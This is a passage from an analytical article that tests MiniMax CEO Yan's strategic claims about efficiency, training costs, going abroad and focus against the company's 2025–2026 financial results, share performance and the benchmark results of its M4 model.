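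It is also cheaper to follow than to lead. Yan acknowledged in the *Global Times* that China started as a follower and that the field's most important discoveries still came from abroad. A company that already knows an approach works can skip many of the failed experiments that the first company paid for. His estimate therefore shows how cheaply a startup can get close to the leaders, but it is little help in estimating the cost of overtaking them.

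The argument is weaker still against ByteDance and Alibaba, because Yan compares China with the United States, and his Chinese rivals are efficient too. 汤 describes how DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have all redesigned their models to avoid unnecessary computing. Companies that publish their models also make such methods easier to copy, and ByteDance can adopt a good method and run it on far more chips.

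#### Whether training gets more expensive

In his July 2025 keynote, which MiniMax published, Yan argued that the cost of training a single model would not rise much. He said developers had more computing power but had stopped making models much larger because users dislike slow ones. They were using the extra power for research, where good ideas and well-designed experiments also matter. He concluded that the gap between companies with a lot of computing power and those with less was narrowing.

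The argument about size has held up poorly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a year later, has about six times as many parameters as MiniMax-01. Speed turned out to be a weak limit on size because a model doesn't have to use all its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V2 uses only a small part of them, and MiniMax's own M2 uses 10 billion of its 230 billion.

The reasoning about research also has a gap. Even if the cost of each final training run stays flat, the total cost of staying competitive rises if companies keep spending more on experiments. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (June 2026) reported that MiniMax and Zhipu were seeking new listings partly to pay for "increasingly expensive competition" in computing power and training. Yan himself told analysts in March that M2 was the work of a company with very limited resources and that he expected more resources to speed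 up its progress.

His statements about computing power have shifted in the same direction. In January 2026 he told the *Global Times* that he did not see computing power or data as sticking points, because innovation could solve both. That autumn he said on the podcast that computing power is always a constraint, especially for a Chinese AI company, and it was the first thing he mentioned when asked about the gap with American models. He added that it had made his team better engineers. Both statements can be true if a shortage slows a company down without stopping it. But the second is more candid and fits the evidence better, because good engineering can't make up for a shortage of chips when competitors also have good engineers.

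### Customers abroad

Yan told the *Global Times* that MiniMax set three principles on its first day: serve users directly, go international and let technology lead. He calls the second "Born Global" and justifies it by saying that AGI must be infrastructure for all humanity. Going abroad also helps commercially, because ByteDance and Tencent control the apps where a startup would look for users in China. Abroad, MiniMax can sell to people who have never used Doubao, at prices that are low by American standards. Yan said that M2 cost a tenth as much as the leading models it competed with.

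MiniMax has followed this principle more consistently than any other. Customers outside China provided more than 70% of its revenue in 2025, and more than half of its income from selling access to its models.

MiniMax still faces giants abroad, including OpenAI, Google and ByteDance, which can promote its AI products on TikTok. MiniMax also reaches some customers through competitors. On the March call, Yan listed Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the cloud providers that offered its models. Governments are another risk. When the *Global Times* asked whether MiniMax had met technology blockades or exclusion from foreign markets, Yan did not say, replying instead that the market was growing and that he paid more attention to the gap with the best companies.

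Yan's point about growth helps his case, because a startup in a fast-growing market can win new customers without taking them from competitors. This works while the growth lasts, but ByteDance can also win customers this way.

### Focus and breadth

In the autumn podcast, Yan told his interviewer, Scottish Mortgage investment manager Lawrence Burns, that MiniMax's advantage over companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba was focus. Large technology companies have to manage many lines of business, while MiniMax concentrates its research on efficient AGI that handles several kinds of media.

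A small company can decide faster than a conglomerate, but MiniMax is not obviously focused. It has developed models for text, images, video, music and speech, along with apps and agents. In *Inside MiniMax's Global AI Platform Experiment*, leonliao adds hardware to the list and describes all of it as a single platform strategy. ByteDance can give each of these areas a team as large as all of MiniMax.

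Alex Yao of JPMorgan raised this problem on the March call, asking whether a rival could move faster by mastering one medium first and adding the others later. Yan replied that greater intelligence required combining media, and that building up the data, methods and staff for each took years. He said his teams could reuse much of their work, and that the total cost was not very high compared with other startups' spending and far below the giants'. By the autumn he had partly conceded the point, saying MiniMax might have progressed faster early on if it had focused on a single medium.

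In December, Yan told partners that MiniMax had narrowed its goals after the disappointing M3 and put the whole company to work on language models. This supports the claim that focus helps a small company, but it also suggests that MiniMax had not been focused enough before.

Yan made his most ambitious claim on the March call, after Gary Yu of Morgan Stanley asked why a startup could become an AI platform when Google and OpenAI wanted the same thing. Yan said MiniMax could develop distinctive models and also build its own products and a community of outside developers around them. Apart from a few large companies, he said, it might be the only startup in Asia able to do both.

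He offered no comparison with Moonshot or Zhipu, which also sell their own products and have many outside developers using their open models. He also admitted that MiniMax's ecosystem was only just beginning. Most importantly, his claim excludes "a few large companies", which in China are the competitors MiniMax has to beat.

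## What MiniMax's own results show about his claims

MiniMax is the best test of Yan's ideas, because he runs it and, as a listed company, it has to publish its accounts. It sold shares at HK$165 each in its January 2026 listing, and DoNews reports that they rose 111% on the first day. The price peaked at HK$1,330 in March, according to 雷达财经's *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026). By 4 December it was HK$155.40, 88% below the peak and 6% below the January issue price. That followed a rise of nearly 40% in the two trading days around the release of M4, MiniMax's newest language model, according to 第一财经.

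### Raising money in a falling market

On 1 June the shares fell almost 16% to HK$708 after MiniMax said it was preparing a second listing in Shanghai, according to Yicai's *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai*. In early July a six-month ban on sales by early shareholders ended, and many of them sold. MiniMax asked investors for another $2 billion the same week. On 10 July the shares closed at HK$268.60 (Liu, 2026, *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day*), about 80% below their peak.

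That day Yan told employees in a memo that he would take no salary until MiniMax achieved AGI. Shen (2026), in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*, reports that Yan also promised to give long-serving staff 4% of the company from his own shares and to put another 1% into a fund for open-source developers. The 4% was worth about HK$3.4 billion ($430 million) at that day's price, so it probably matters much more than the salary. Yan considers talent the industry's biggest barrier, and rivals can more easily hire people whose shares have just lost most of their value.

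The fundraising succeeded within a week. MiniMax sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each and issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, according to its announcement, *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). After fees it received HK$15.9 billion, or about $2 billion. It planned to spend 80% of this on computing infrastructure and model research, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026).

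MiniMax's convertible bonds are loans that lenders can exchange for shares at a fixed price of HK$335 each. MiniMax pays no interest on them, but they fall due in 2027. Lenders who exchanged them at December's share price would lose more than half their money. Unless the share price more than doubles, MiniMax will probably have to repay about $830 million in cash.

The mainland listing is still at an early stage. MiniMax signed an agreement with CITIC Securities on 29 May to prepare for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. The preparation was still under way on 13 October, the end of the period covered by the latest progress report, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026). MiniMax can apply to list only once it is complete, and the exchanges have recently accepted few applications.

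### Revenue and losses

MiniMax earned $79.0 million in revenue in 2025, up from $30.5 million in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it earned $116.6 million, 283% more than a year earlier, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

MiniMax's official loss for 2025 was $1.87 billion, but most of that was not money it had spent. Before the listing, the company had to count some investors' shares as a debt, and the debt grew as the company became more valuable. The adjusted loss, which excludes that increase, share-based pay and listing costs, was $250.9 million. From 2022 to 2025, official losses totaled nearly $2.7 billion and adjusted losses about $600 million.

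Subtracting MiniMax's first-half 2025 results from its full-year results gives second-half figures, which its year-on-year comparisons don't show.

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.4 million | $48.6 million | $116.6 million |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $124.3 million | about $129 million | $296.9 million |
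| Adjusted loss | $138.7 million | $112.1 million | $293.0 million |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $4.56 | $2.31 | $2.51 |

MiniMax's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) improved from a year earlier, which the company credits to more efficient infrastructure, but fell by almost half from the previous six months. The recent fall is awkward for Yan, who expects to reach profit by lowering inference costs. If the savings he reported in March lasted, MiniMax must have passed most of them on to customers through lower prices or sold more of its less profitable services.

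At a margin of 17.9%, MiniMax would have needed about $1.7 billion of revenue in six months to cover its research spending, roughly 14 times its actual revenue. When China Daily asked Yan in May when the company would be profitable, he replied that the industry's main concern was still to speed up development.

Growth may have accelerated since June. MiniMax's annualized revenue for August was reportedly more than $800 million, or about $67 million for the month, compared with a monthly average of $19 million in the first half. The accounts stop at 30 June and contain no annualized figure, so they can't confirm this. Even if the report is right, $67 million at the first-half margin would leave about $12 million of gross profit, while research was costing almost $50 million a month.

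MiniMax can afford these losses for a while. It had $1.32 billion in cash and financial investments at the end of June. With the July money added and enough set aside to repay the bonds, it would have about $2.5 billion, which would cover a little over four years of losses at the first-half rate. But that rate is rising, and adjusted losses do not include the full price of new equipment when the company buys it.

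### Serving users directly

Yan counts serving users directly among MiniMax's founding principles. The company's own apps and other AI products brought in 70% of revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 37% in the first half of 2026. The other 63% came from what the company calls its "Open Platform and other AI-based enterprise services", which mainly means selling access to its models. Enterprise business reportedly supplied over 80% of revenue in August, but the accounts end before then, so they can't confirm this figure either.

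Revenue from MiniMax's apps doubled to $42.6 million, while revenue from its platform grew eightfold to $73.9 million. MiniMax still serves some individual users directly through the platform, including programmers who pay for its Token Plan. But most of its growth now comes from the platform, where customers can easily change suppliers and Alibaba and ByteDance can undercut its prices.

The shift fits Yan's other belief, that the model is the real product. The results also support his case against buying users with advertisements. MiniMax cut its selling and distribution costs by 18%, to $27.0 million, while its revenue almost quadrupled. These costs fell from $1.08 per dollar of revenue to 23 cents.

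Foreign customers supplied 61% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 72% a year earlier, because sales in mainland China grew more than fivefold. That growth is encouraging for a startup that went abroad partly to avoid larger competitors at home, although the accounts do not separate the Chinese customers of its apps from those of its platform.

### M3, M4 and the case for focus

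MiniMax released M3 on 1 June 2026, and it disappointed. At the company's partner day on 6 December, Yan blamed the way he had organised the company. He said that only one department had been working on language models, and that a company that makes large models should have everyone working on them. He also said that for the previous five months the whole company had pursued the single goal of making its models more intelligent.

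M4 came out on 3 December. It scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, compared with 19 for M3, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.1, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 2% for M3 to 56% for M4.

Focus is unlikely to be the whole explanation. MiniMax began designing M4 a year before its release, long before the reorganisation. Yan said the company did not then have enough computing power or high-quality data, a good enough model design, or a large reinforcement learning system. Reorganising alone would not have solved these problems. Over the year MiniMax rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure, including chip clusters, storage and the "sandboxes" in which models practise tasks safely. It also raised $2 billion. Without that money,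 even a focused company might have made a weak model.

MiniMax also kept working on things other than language. It released the H3 video model shortly after the end of June, and Yan spent part of the partner day on video, predicting that people would be able to interact with generated video in real time within months. According to 凤凰网科技, he said people had downloaded H3 200 million times in two months. The company's most popular open model therefore came from outside the language work he now puts first. M3.1 Flash, a language model released in October during the five months of focus, had a lukewarm reception.

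For much of 2026, then, MiniMax had the same problem that Yan attributes to large companies, and it had only a few hundred employees to spread across its projects. If focus helped M4, MiniMax gained that focus by giving up a way of working that Yan had chosen.

### M4 against its Chinese rivals

Yan told partners that M4 was probably the best model in China but rated only 50 points inside MiniMax. The table gives Artificial Analysis's scores for M4 and three Chinese rivals, as reported by IT之家.

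| Model | Intelligence Index | FrontierCode (work on whole software projects) | Terminal-Bench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | 47 | 33% | 56% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 25% | 68% |
| Zhipu GLM-5.4 | – | 28% | – |
| Alibaba Qwen4 Max | – | 26% | – |

K3.1 Pro had 55 points in October, so Artificial Analysis has probably made its index harder since then, and the old and new scores are not comparable. M4 and K3.1 Pro are level on the current version, though M4 is clearly better at one kind of programming and clearly worse at another. Given the tie, "probably the best" is a defensible opinion, but these figures don't include ByteDance, whose best model MiniMax would also need to beat.

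M4 costs an average of $1.74 to complete one of the index's tasks, against $3.68 for its closest rival, K3.1 Pro. But it is slow. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* reports 16.9 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 for similar models, and twice the median number of tokens. In *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, 有机大橘子 (2026) found over two days of testing that making a web page usually took at least ten minutes. The skiing game M4 made was better than the one from OpenAI's cheaper Sol model but not as good as the one from Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

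The same review ranks M4 twelfth in the world and joint first among open models, since the eleven models above it are all closed. The open-model ranking is premature. Artificial Analysis currently lists M4 as proprietary, and *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (Mo, 2026) reports that MiniMax planned to publish the weights some weeks after the launch.

### The cost of a larger model

In July 2025 Yan argued that the cost of training a single model would not rise much, partly because developers had stopped making models much larger. MiniMax has since made its own models much larger. From M2 to M4, the total number of parameters grew about 12-fold, from 230 billion to 2.74 trillion, and the number used for each token grew 6.6-fold, from 10 billion to 66 billion.

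The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. On the same data, M4 would therefore need about 6.6 times as much computing as M2. To spend the same amount, MiniMax would have had to cut its cost per unit of computing by about 85%.

MiniMax has made some large gains in efficiency. While a model writes, it keeps data about the earlier text in the fast memory attached to the chip, and Chinese chips have relatively little of this memory. MiniMax reports that M4 stores a quarter as much of this data per token as the company's previous design. M4 also keeps most of the data on ordinary solid-state drives. The system predicts which data the model will need next and loads it while the chip is working on the previous step, so the slower drives do not delay the model. In MiniMax's own comparison, M4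 produces three times as much text per Huawei chip as Kimi K3.1 does per Nvidia GB300, a much more powerful chip. The low price per task is independent evidence of efficiency, though a company can also sell below cost.

Even so, MiniMax's spending on reinforcement learning has risen sharply. This stage of training cost about $530,000 for M1 in 2025. For M4, MiniMax used on the order of 10,000 chips for two months, training or testing 30 to 40 models at a time. If all the chips ran constantly, at the $2 an hour per chip that MiniMax paid for M1, they would have cost about $29 million, more than 50 times as much. The real figure could be quite different, because the chips are not the same and some of the work was experimental.

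MiniMax's accounts also cast doubt on Yan's claim. The company spent more on research in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it attributes the increase mainly to cloud computing for training. This doesn't strictly refute Yan, who was talking about the cost of one model rather than a company's whole research budget. But he has dropped his premise about size, telling partners that one very big reason Chinese models had improved more slowly than foreign ones was that their base models were not large enough.

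The next model will probably need even more computing. M4's reinforcement learning used 20% as much computing as its pretraining, and Yan wants to raise reinforcement learning's share to half of all computing, according to 第一财经. If pretraining stays the same size, the two stages together would need 67% more computing than they did for M4. Better engineering may provide some of that increase, since MiniMax says it made its reinforcement learning system about five times as productive while training M4.
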